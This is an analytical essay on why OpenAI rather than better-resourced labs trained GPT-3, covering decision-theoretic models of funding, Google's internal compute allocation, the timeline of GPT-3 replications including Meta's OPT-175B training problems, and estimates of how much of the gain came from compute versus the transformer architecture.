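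It was unclear whether the tests had shown GPT-3's full ability. Nost compares good testing to putting food at the end of a maze, so that the mouse has a reason to show what it can do. Fine-tuning does something similar for a language model, but prompting doesn't, because the model was trained to continue text rather than to give its best answer, and the prompt may not make the task clear. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a few examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller. So either GPT-3 was far more capable than the tests had shown, or making the network 500 times larger had added very little.

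Translation shows the problem. When another pseudonymous writer, janus, tried to replicate OpenAI's results, GPT-3 often failed without examples because it didn't attempt a translation and instead produced output such as a blank line or more French. It seems that GPT-3 could already translate and that the examples in the prompt helped it identify the task. If so, part of what looked like learning was the model identifying the task, and larger models are better at that too.

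Nost is also the source of the complaint that GPT-3 was "a disappointing paper". The complaint was about the paper and its tests, not the model. Nost likened it to finding a superintelligent alien and reporting only its IQ score while drunk and playing eight games of chess. Gwern's follow-up essay of May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, uses the phrase somewhat differently, presenting it as the consensus when GPT-3 came out, among people who scoffed at the waste of training so large a model for moderate gains. Whatever the consensus was, it changed within half a year, by which time the paper had won a best-paper award and people were explaining that the result had been obvious.

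Some parts of the critique have held up better than others. By the time it went online in November 2021, Nost no longer fully endorsed it and had added a note that early results from a large set of new tests showed some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. The prediction that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning, and that little would come of it, looks much worse now. Astral Codex Ten reports that by early 2026, AI systems were completing tasks that take people hours. But those systems also benefited from several years of algorithmic improvements, so they can't show that size alone would have been enough.

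None of this makes the 2020 argument sound, because an enthusiast can be right on weak evidence. It may even support the case that belief was scarce. If GPT-3 left room for reasonable doubt about the fourth claim, there was more room in 2019, before the jump, and the evidence then would have persuaded only people already inclined to believe.

### When would a doubter fund the run?

We can't observe what a company believes, only what it does. A simple decision rule shows how far apart the two can be. Fund the run if

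p × V > C + F

where p is the probability of success, V the payoff, C the cost and F the value of whatever the company gives up by using its people and machines this way. Rearranged, the lowest probability that justifies the run is (C + F) ÷ V.

The table uses Jones's figure of $15 million for the cost of GPT-3's compute and labour. The other sums are invented to show how the rule works.

| Who is deciding | Cost | Forgone | Payoff | Lowest probability worth funding |
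|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory with nothing better to do | $15 million | $0 | $300 million | 5% |
| Large company that must delay other work | $15 million | $60 million | $300 million | 25% |
| The same company, expecting a larger payoff | $15 million | $60 million | $10 billion | 0.75% |

Suppose the small laboratory and the large company both give the run a 10 per cent chance of success and expect a payoff of $300 million. The laboratory goes ahead and the company doesn't. A historian who saw only the outcome would say that the laboratory had conviction, although both believed the same thing.

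OpenAI may have been close to the first row, and Gwern says so himself. He writes that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach and was always going to be an also-ran, so if it was wrong about scaling it would "have no regret". The point is shrewd but hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay, because a laboratory with nothing to lose doesn't need much courage.

He probably overstates it. OpenAI had other uses for its machines and staff, including the Dota project and a robot hand. And $15 million was more than a tenth of all the donations it had ever received, so each dollar mattered more to OpenAI than it would have to Google.

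The third row of the table supports Gwern's argument better. If the payoff is as large as the enthusiasts thought, even a company with a lot to give up should go ahead at odds of less than 1 in 100. We then learn more from a refusal than from an acceptance, because a refusal means that the company gave scaling almost no chance, expected a much smaller payoff, or left the decision to people who would bear the costs and see little of the reward.

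There was also another option, which was to let OpenAI go first. Say that a rival can watch the result and copy it if it works, at the price of losing an amount L by being late. Going first is worth pV − (C + F). Waiting is worth p(V − L − C − F), because the rival pays only if the run has succeeded. Going first is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × (C + F)

With the large company's figures and an even chance of success, going first would be worthwhile only if being late cost more than $75 million. With a one-in-four chance, the threshold rises to $225 million. A company that expected to catch up easily could have believed in scaling and still waited. Gwern himself quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, since a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to solving it. This is a good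 reason to wait, at least when the competitor publishes its results.

Written forecasts would be better evidence of belief than actions are, but hardly any exist. In December 2020 Gwern noted that almost no researcher had gone on record about what models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do, just as nobody had for GPT-3. That includes the researchers at OpenAI. We mostly infer their conviction, and their rivals' lack of it, from what they did.

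### The believers who lost

Gwern writes that in 2010 everyone who truly believed in deep learning could have fitted into a conference room, and he honours the "fanatics" who turned out to be right. But we know their names because they were right. If twenty laboratories each stake everything on a different idea and one idea works, all twenty will have had great conviction, so conviction does not distinguish the winner from the rest.

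*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* contains two candidates for the losing side. One is the Japanese carmakers who kept promoting hydrogen cars long after Gwern thought they should have stopped. In 2025 he added that they were still doing so. The other is neural architecture search, which uses large amounts of compute to have software design the network. Gwern says he used to be very interested in it, but he now thinks it was a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard design. The people who worked on it also believed in using a lot of compute, but to search for better designs.

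OpenAI is a third example. In early 2018 its leaders were still betting on self-play, which language models overtook within about two years. They were as confident in self-play as they later were in language models, so confidence can't be what separated the better bet from the worse one. It helped that they were willing to shift computing power when the evidence changed.

The failures count against the lesson many readers draw from GPT-3, that a company with enough conviction will be proved right. They don't show that belief was unimportant in 2020. Somebody had to think the run was worth trying, even if conviction is an unreliable guide to what will work.

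### How the predictions turned out

| Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, July 2020 | Companies could immediately afford a run 100 times larger | Probably right about the money, wrong about the machines |
| Jones, July 2020 | Such projects would follow within months | Wrong |
| Gwern, 2020 | Few organisations would change their approach, and an arms race was unlikely | Wrong within about two years |
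| Cotra, 2020 | The path of spending on training | Close |
| Gwern, May 2022 | Large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong after ChatGPT |

Jones's hundredfold run had not happened by the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training compute, but an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP makes it about 64 times GPT-3's. That is six doublings in 34 months, or one every five to six months. In 2020 Gwern had worked through an extrapolation in which the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months, and at that pace the same increase would have taken 20 months. The jump also came from OpenAI itself, not from a rival that GPT-3 had persuaded to scale up.

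Hardware as well as money limited how soon a company could do a training run 100 times larger than GPT-3's. On GPT-3's 10,000 processors, it would have taken four years instead of 15 days. To finish in three months, a company would have needed about 167,000 V100s, which would have cost $1.7 billion at Jones's figure of $10,000 each. That is more processors than Sutskever thought all of Google Brain had in 2017. Newer chips would have reduced the number, but no company, however strongly it believed in scaling, could have bought, housed and connected that many in a few months.

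Nine months later, Jones called his post "shrill" and said that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He had assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 roughly as he did, but he had dropped everything to work on AI safety and knew of nobody else who had. He still thought the budgets were large enough, but wrote that persuading the people who controlled them was apparently "much harder than I thought", which is close to what Gwern had said all along.

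Gwern was right for about a year and then increasingly wrong. The lack of belief that he had thought incurable lasted about two years at most. He had added his prediction about an arms race to the essay's summary some time after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users. By May 2022, his *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* described a field in which several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, Facebook was releasing one to the public, and DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scale. In October 2025 he added the words "Roughly, yes" to the original essay, where he had asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

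Gwern calls his 2022 forecast about public access his most important wrong prediction of that year. Google and the other large companies were cautious until ChatGPT became enormously popular, and then they panicked. He doesn't feel bad about missing this, because he thinks nobody expected it, even at OpenAI.

The decision rule helps explain why some companies acted after ChatGPT but not after GPT-3. GPT-3 was evidence about p, the chance that a larger model would be more capable. ChatGPT hardly changed p, but it showed how many people wanted to use such a model, which is evidence about V, the payoff. If the panic began only after ChatGPT, the managers at Google may have doubted the value of a large language model at least as much as they doubted that scaling would work.

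## Why larger laboratories did not go first, and how fast others followed

Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were building bigger language models in the year before GPT-3. Their largest models grew from 8.3 billion parameters in Nvidia's Megatron-LM to 17 billion in Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with Google's T5 in between.

That doubled the size of the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) in five months. At that pace, somebody would have reached 175 billion parameters around June 2021. Two points make a weak trend, but this one suggests OpenAI was about a year early. The question is why companies with far more processors than OpenAI didn't skip the intermediate sizes.

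Google did take a very large step in scale, but with sparse models. In June 2020 it published GShard, a translation model with 600 billion parameters, and in January 2021 the Switch Transformer, with 1.6 trillion. Noam Shazeer was an author of both, so he had his trillion-parameter model within eight months of GPT-3. Facebook, now Meta, also made its largest models sparse. By 2021 it had released a sparse model with 1.1 trillion parameters but no dense one above 13 billion (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*).

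Jeff Dean, who co-founded Google Brain, says sparse models reach the same quality as dense ones with roughly a tenth of the compute. Google's researchers may have chosen sparse models because they thought they were better, or because they wanted an enormous model and couldn't get the chips for a dense one.

### Google's market in processors

David Luan, who led Google's language-model effort for about a year after leaving OpenAI, thinks Google's researchers couldn't get the chips for a giant run. He blames Google Brain's system of computing credits. The price of computing time moved with supply and demand, so a giant run needed the credits of 19 or 20 colleagues.

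That many people rarely all agree, even if most are sympathetic. If each of 19 colleagues independently has a 90% chance of saying yes, all of them will say yes only about one time in seven. A researcher who gave up her credits might also have to give up a paper, while most of the praise for the giant model would go to the people who had proposed it. So a run might not happen even if it was worth more to Google than the 20 projects it would displace.

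Luan told Latent Space that a research leader should act a little like an investment portfolio manager: persuade people to work on a few good ideas, move resources to the ones that succeed and shut down the rest. He says Google did not work this way when he was there. If it had, he thinks, somebody would have given Shazeer half of Google's TPU chips, and Google "would have destroyed us".

OpenAI had a practical reason to work differently. When Luan arrived there, part of his job was explaining why anyone should join a laboratory that looked like a smaller Google Brain. He answered that OpenAI would pick a few large scientific results and do whatever it took to achieve them. He also credits Ilya Sutskever's constant talk of a world covered in data centres. But he says that even at OpenAI, it wasn't clear that this was the right approach until results started to come in.

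Luan's explanation of what happened in 2019 is partly an inference, because he saw Google's credit market from the inside only after GPT-3. He was at OpenAI during the GPT-3 scale-up, and he left Google to found Adept in January 2022. Still, he saw that even when anyone at Google could read the GPT-3 paper, someone who believed in scaling had to go round asking for credits.

Someone who thinks belief was the scarce input could reply that the credits worked like votes. If most of Brain's researchers had expected a giant language model to transform the field, they would have pooled their credits to get their names on it. I find this argument fairly strong in its general form, but it changes the claim.

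Some people at Google believed in scaling, but they were too few, and none had the authority to overrule everyone else. At OpenAI, the support of a few convinced leaders was enough for the company to make the bet.

### What other people at Google say

Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, told Latent Space in February 2026 that he would "somewhat agree" with Luan's account. He recalled writing a one-page memo that told colleagues they were being stupid to fragment their resources. Google Brain was working on large language models, other Google groups on models that handle images as well as text, and DeepMind on its own projects, including Chinchilla and Flamingo. The memo led to Gemini, a single model for the whole company.

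Chinchilla and Flamingo both date from 2022, so Dean was describing Google about two years after GPT-3. He also described teams building competing models, whereas Luan complained about individuals competing for chips. Dean's answer therefore confirms that Google spread its people and processors thinly, but not that the credits were to blame in 2019.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023. Dean told Fortune (2024) that the merger let the two labs "pool the compute" for one large effort. In August 2026, industry analysts at SemiAnalysis still complained of "poor compute allocation" at DeepMind.

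Dean and Shazeer both say they believed in scale early. Around 2012 Dean's team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network about 50 times larger than any before it. The network recognised images so well that he wanted to keep going. He recalls that the team's motto for the next six or seven years was "bigger model, more data, better results", though they never wrote a sophisticated analysis of scaling.

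In February 2025, while co-leading Gemini with Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that early neural language models had convinced him that predicting the next word was "the best problem in the world". He said the problem is simple to state, the web supplies trillions of free examples, and a system that did it well enough could do almost anything. He was recalling this long after the argument was over, but it fits his early interest in trillion-parameter models.

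Google co-founder Sergey Brin gives the best evidence that the company lacked belief. In a Stanford talk, published as Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025), he said that Google "for sure messed up". By his account, it published the transformer in 2017 but didn't take it very seriously, didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute, and was too scared to show chatbots to the public because they "say dumb things". He called OpenAI's decision to pursue the idea "a super smart insight".

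Brin also said that Google had invested heavily in data centres and had been designing its own AI chips for about 12 years, so the underinvestment he regrets was in this use of the machines. He recalls that in the early days of Dean's project, which was in his division, he told Dean to do whatever he wanted. When Dean reported that the network could tell cats from dogs, Brin said "okay, cool". Such hands-off management suits research that needs a modest share of the machines, but a giant training run needs someone senior to take processors away from other people.

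These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Several senior researchers believed in scale, but many of their colleagues wanted the chips for other work, and the founders weren't interested enough to intervene.

### Caution and the lack of a product

Meena, a large chatbot project at Google, got far without much support from management. Its creator, Daniel De Freitas, recruited what Shazeer called "an army of 20% helpers", colleagues who worked on it during the part of their week that Google allowed for side projects. Shazeer told Business Insider (2023) that Google held back from releasing a chatbot because large companies worry about products that can say anything, and weigh "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain".

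Fear of embarrassment explains why the public couldn't use Meena, but not why Google didn't train a larger model. Google could have published the results and kept the model private, as it did with Meena. Caution could still have discouraged Google from training a larger model, because a model the company never releases has little commercial value.

Google also had products that used language models, but small, fast models suited those products better. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dean described a translation system from about 2007 that had won a government contest but was too slow to launch, because it took 12 hours to translate a sentence. He spent two or three months redesigning how it stored its word statistics, which cut the time to about a tenth of a second.

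A model of GPT-3's size would have raised the same difficulty on a much larger scale. At two operations per parameter, it needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations to process a token. Suppose Google had used such a model to answer a million searches a minute, at 100 tokens an answer:

10⁶ × 100 × 3.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 60 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

At the 28 teraflop/s that Li assumed for a V100, this would require about 21,000 processors running continuously, twice as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. By 2025 Google was handling ten million searches a minute, according to Brin's host at Stanford. OpenAI had no search engine to run, so it could sell a slow and expensive model to the few customers who wanted one.

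Microsoft had less reason than Google to attempt its own GPT-3, because after July 2019 it owned a share of OpenAI and would benefit anyway if scaling worked. It was also giving OpenAI machines that Microsoft's own researchers wanted.

### DeepMind's taste in problems

In the essay *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former employee argues that DeepMind had the skills and resources to build GPT-3 but didn't because of its research philosophy. DeepMind liked problems it could visibly solve, such as Go or predicting the shapes of proteins, but GPT-3's release didn't "solve" anything. DeepMind also valued papers in leading journals, and machine learning reviewers often reject engineering work for lack of novelty. OpenAI cared more about building systems that seemed intelligent to their users, and comparatively few of GPT-3's authors had elite academic backgrounds in machine learning.

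According to the essay, scaling was also risky because in 2019 it was far from clear that lowering a model's loss on a large part of the internet would produce such useful abilities. OpenAI had something to prove because many people thought it lacked focus, while DeepMind already had AlphaGo.

This argument is partly convincing. GPT-3 did have a measurable target, because the scaling law predicted its loss, but a loss of 1.73 nats would not have been major news. The point about prestige is weaker, since the GPT-3 paper won a best-paper award, although nobody could have counted on that in 2019.

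DeepMind was also more active than the essay implies. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, recalled that people who worked on Gopher began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 then added an organisational push. If he is right, DeepMind started on large language models before it saw GPT-3's results, and its philosophy made it slower and less committed but did not stop it from pursuing them.

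### The copies

If belief in scaling was the scarce input, the GPT-3 paper should have convinced everyone who read it. Laboratories that had held back only because of doubt could then have started at once, and their models should have appeared about as quickly as engineers could build them.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, announced a replication of the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 in August 2019. OpenAI had announced the model six months earlier and still hadn't released the full version. The students trained their copy on processors that Google lent to researchers for free, partly to advertise its chips. Gokaslan later said that with Nvidia's Megatron-LM code and enough money, a high-school student could do it.

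GPT-3 took much longer. The table counts calendar months from its announcement in May 2020.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory, China | April 2021 | 200 billion | 11 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 billion | 12 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 billion | 15 |
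| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 17 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 19 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 23 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | 24 |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international research collaboration | July 2022 | 176 billion | 26 |

Google and Meta had the most processors but were among the last on the list to announce a model, after a South Korean search company and an Israeli start-up. PanGu-alpha's early date makes it look more impressive than it was, because its developers trained the largest version on far less text than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

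Announcement dates also exaggerate how long some of the work took. According to *Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020. It therefore had a model larger than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI's paper, but did not announce it for another year. Gwern's last update on rivals' inaction was on 26 October 2020, just before the training began.

A senior member of OpenAI told Toby Shevlane, a researcher who studied how laboratories release their models, that the company had also kept quiet, holding back the GPT-3 paper for months while worrying that someone else would publish first. Luan had the same fear during training. These fears are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody else believed in scaling.

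The public record is also roughly what we would expect if GPT-3 had changed nobody's plans. If model sizes had kept doubling every five months, as they had before GPT-3, other companies would have reached its size around June 2021. The first two did so in April and May. These dates don't show a rush by companies that had been waiting only for proof that scaling worked, though we can't tell whether the earlier pace would have continued without GPT-3.

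Waiting also made training easier because processors improved. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 of Nvidia's newer A100 processors, at up to 147 teraflop/s each. That was about six times the 24.6 teraflop/s of OpenAI's V100s, and Meta needed only a tenth as many processors. Other laboratories would probably have built some of these large models anyway as chips improved, even without OpenAI's example.

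Groups that believed in scaling still needed processors. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, set out to replicate GPT-3 and had reached 20 billion parameters by early 2022, using processors that a cloud company donated. BigScience got further because French research agencies gave it €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer.

### Inside Meta's training run

OPT-175B is the best test of how much a competent team could do with OpenAI's published method, because Meta set out to match GPT-3 and released a logbook of what went wrong. Meta's engineers copied GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288, and mostly kept its other settings to reduce the risk of instability. They followed Nvidia's public code for the settings that controlled the size of the random starting weights. By then, that code included a script for training a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

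Hardware was the first source of trouble. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts over two months and estimate that the system restarted itself more than 70 further times. For each manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They swapped out over 100 machines, although the run used only 124 at a time, assuming the usual eight processors per machine.

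*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey of training systems, counts over 40 interruptions in one two-week period in Meta's records. It also gives figures for Llama 3, which Meta trained on a much larger cluster a few years later. The figures for BLOOM come from *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model.

| Run | Processors | Reported stoppages | Weekly rate per 1,000 processors |
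|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | at least 105 in two months | about 12 |
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 a week | about 4 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | about 4 |

The three teams counted slightly different things, since BLOOM's figure covers only processor failures and Llama 3's covers every interruption. Even so, the OPT run stopped about three times as often, for its size, as either of the others. The lower rate for Llama 3 suggests that Meta had learned a lot about running large clusters since OPT, or at least had bought more reliable ones.

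The second problem was that the loss sometimes diverged, meaning it shot up instead of falling. When this happened, Meta went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continued with a lower learning rate. Meta stored the parameters as 16-bit numbers, which can't represent very small values, so the software multiplied the loss by a large factor to stop tiny adjustments from rounding to zero. It cut the factor whenever a number grew too large to store. When the loss diverged, this factor tended to crash to zero, while the values in the network's last layer grew sharply. The engineers learned to choose a copy saved while the factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's values shrank.

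They tried other fixes while the model was training. Early on, they lowered the cap on the size of each adjustment from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They switched to a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled, so they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor stopped only some divergences. A newer version of Nvidia's software made the run faster and more stable.

Meta may have caused some of this trouble itself. It used twice the peak learning rate that Brown and colleagues list for GPT-3, and smaller batches (2 million tokens instead of 3.2 million). Both changes tend to make training less stable. Meta's engineers could have copied the published learning rate, but they could not have known how much it mattered until they tried another.

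BLOOM's developers had a similar failure with an earlier, smaller test model. Training of that 104-billion-parameter model had diverged beyond repair, and they suspected its 16-bit number format. For BLOOM they switched to bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of values, and the problem went away. Neither team needed a new theory, but each found its fix by observing a failure in a large model.

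### How close did they come?

Meta's own tests suggest that OPT-175B nearly matched GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues reused OpenAI's prompts on 16 standard tasks. Without examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, both families of models gave erratic results, probably because the test sets were small (one had only 56 questions). With examples in the prompt, OPT's average was lower than GPT-3's, although the gap varied widely by task.

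Some of that gap may come from the testing. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service and couldn't reproduce OpenAI's published score. OPT did better than GPT-3 on some tests, including one for detecting hate speech, where it was much better, perhaps because its training data included a lot of unmoderated discussion from Reddit. It also showed slightly more stereotyping on a test of social bias, which Zhang and colleagues blame on the same kind of data.

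The training text could explain much of the remaining shortfall. Meta planned to train on 300 billion tokens from a corpus of about 180 billion, so it would use each token about 1.7 times on average. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text. BLOOM is even harder to compare with GPT-3 because BigScience deliberately divided its training text among 46 languages, so a lower score in English wouldn't prove that its engineers were less skilled.

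These results roughly show how much tacit knowledge mattered. At its top speed, Meta's cluster could have processed 300 billion tokens in about 25 days, but the engineers spent two months dealing with failures. Inexperience and bad hardware together may have delayed Meta by about a month and made its model slightly weaker. That would be a serious setback for a university, but a company that could afford the processors could also tolerate the delay. The delay can't account for most of the two years between GPT-3 and OPT.

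### Did GPT-3 give away the secret?

The GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, gave other laboratories training settings that worked. Before then, a company that wanted a 175-billion-parameter model had to choose its shape, batch size and learning rate without knowing whether any combination would work for a full training run. Afterwards it could copy GPT-3's settings, as Meta mostly did. BigScience also took settings for its model, BLOOM, from the GPT-3 paper and from Kaplan and colleagues. When Hoffmann and colleagues published their revised scaling law midway through BLOOM's training, BigScience responded by adding 25 billion tokens to the run.

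For a company that had doubted scaling, GPT-3's result mattered more than its settings. In the earlier example of a large company with other uses for its machines, a run was worth funding only if it had at least a 25 per cent chance of success. A manager who put the chance at 10 per cent in 2019 would have refused then, but agreed in June 2020 because the result had raised that estimate above 25 per cent. Such a change could have been decisive for Naver or AI21 Labs, whose models appeared within 15 months of GPT-3.

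This explanation fits Google less well. GPT-3 could remove doubt about whether a giant model would work, but Google also needed someone to decide whose projects would give up resources for one. Shazeer was already convinced, and the paper didn't get him any chips. It did give him and others a better argument to use with colleagues and managers, which is probably what Irving meant by an organisational push at DeepMind. But Luan still found researchers trading credits at Google after GPT-3, PaLM took almost two years to appear, and Dean was still writing memos about fragmented resources after PaLM came out.

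## How much of the gain came from compute and how much from ideas

After GPT-3, the laboratories that trained models with more than 175 billion parameters all used transformers. People often credit the gains of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to spending and take the transformer for granted. To find out how much of the gain the same spending would have produced without the transformer, we need a way to compare a better method with a bigger budget.

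### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare compute and ideas using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 100 petaflop/s-days to reach a loss of 2.5 nats and a new one needs 20, the new method's gain is 5. Switching to it has the same effect as running the old method with five times the compute.

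The gain from a new method can vary with the compute budget. To reach a loss of 2.2 nats, the old method might need 1,000 petaflop/s-days and the new one 50, a 20-fold gain. If the gain is much smaller at small budgets, someone who tested both methods only there would badly underrate the new one. Much of the disagreement about compute and ideas is over whether the gains from real improvements grow with budget in this way.

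### A 22,000-fold gain, perhaps

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a modified scaling law in which a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and training data than it really has. This bonus grows by a fixed percentage every year.

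On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (the 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 14 months), so it fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period, so compute contributed a little under two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues never observe a gain of even 10,000 in their data. They note that developers tended to introduce new methods and larger models at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

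A more serious problem is that Ho and colleagues assumed all laboratories had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can distort the result, because laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. A laboratory with excellent methods may stop at a modest dataset because it is already ahead. Extra data then appears to help less than it really does.

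The effect could be very large. In experiments that hold the method fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but in Ho and colleagues' fit it is about 0.04. Halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes 6.5 times as much data with an exponent of 0.37, and 34 million times as much with 0.04. The lower exponent makes a small yearly improvement in methods look like an enormous increase in data. Whitfill's rough estimate is that Ho and colleagues overstate progress by a factor of nine.

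The ninefold correction applies to the yearly growth rate, not to the total gain of 22,000-fold. If the whole estimate is wrong by that factor, efficiency doubled every six years instead of every eight months, and the total gain from 2014 to 2023 was only about threefold. That is hard to believe, because even tests on tiny models have found larger gains. Whitfill calls the calculation "very much a first-pass argument" and says the bias could run the other way, since laboratories with the best methods may also build the largest datasets.

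Anson Ho later called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He still thinks progress is fast, and his best guess is now a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That estimate includes better data and improvements made after the main training run.

### Testing the ideas one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

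Most of the changes helped little. A newer activation function (the simple operation that lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships) gave a gain of 1.17. A better way of marking each token's position gave 1.44, and different schedules for lowering the learning rate made less than 5 per cent difference. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving the layer normalisation, essentially as OpenAI had done in GPT-2, so that change may have been worth nearly a doubling of compute.

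The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together with the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with a transformer gives a predicted total of 21.7 times, but the measured total was only 7.9 times. Removing one part from a design built around it makes the part look more important than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T.

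Adding generous estimates from other research for sparse models, better data and better tokenizers brings the total to about 76. The full 22,000 is still nearly 300 times larger.

### An advantage that grows

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some ideas are worth more at larger budgets. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that had dominated language modelling before 2017. An LSTM has small internal gates that control what its running summary of the text remembers and forgets. They trained each type at a range of sizes and fitted these curves, with C for compute in FLOP:

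- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067
- transformer with older components: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^−0.089
- modern transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the improvements since 2017 give about the same gain at any budget. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so it falls further behind as the budget grows. The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Based on the curves, it was about 77-fold at typical 2017 budgets.

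The next table extends the curves to a typical budget for 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives each gain's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Sparse models and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
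| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two ideas therefore account for 88 per cent of the gain. The total is within a factor of seven of Ho and colleagues' estimate, and better data could explain some of the difference.

These conclusions are extrapolated a long way from very small models. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. By the six-times rule, training that LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 budget is over 100,000 times larger. Ho describes an earlier version of the work as "heroically extrapolating". If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's is wrong by up to a quarter in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves are right at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

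The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap.

Other estimates of the transformer's advantage are lower. Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho and colleagues with a figure of 60, but Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The higher number probably comes from an earlier translation study cited by Ho and colleagues, which found a 61-fold gain.

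### GPT-3 as an LSTM

These results let us estimate what OpenAI would have got for its money without the transformer. If the transformer's advantage was 77-fold in 2017 and grows with compute, it was at least 77-fold at GPT-3's scale. An LSTM trained with GPT-3's compute would then have matched a transformer trained with at most

3.15 × 10²³ ÷ 77 ≈ 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about 47 petaflop/s-days. Outside estimates of GPT-2's compute run from 2.5 × 10²⁰ to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the result is in the same range. OpenAI could have spent GPT-3's entire budget on an LSTM and ended up with something like GPT-2.

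The answer depends heavily on the size of the advantage, as the next table shows. The table's last row extends the LSTM and older-transformer curves to GPT-3's compute.

| Transformer's advantage | Matching transformer's compute (FLOP) | Petaflop/s-days | Comparable OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (Ho and colleagues) | 4.4 × 10²² | about 510 | Between the 13-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 |
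| 77 (Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 budgets) | 4.1 × 10²¹ | about 47 | The version of GPT-3 with about 3 billion parameters |
| about 510 (extended curves) | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | about 7 | GPT-2, by the lower estimates |

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern instead writes that "even RNNs probably would've worked" (recurrent networks, such as the LSTM) and that transformers seem to matter mostly for their efficiency. In his account, the field lacked compute and data on a scale that no one would risk until a few true believers got hold of a few million dollars' worth of compute.

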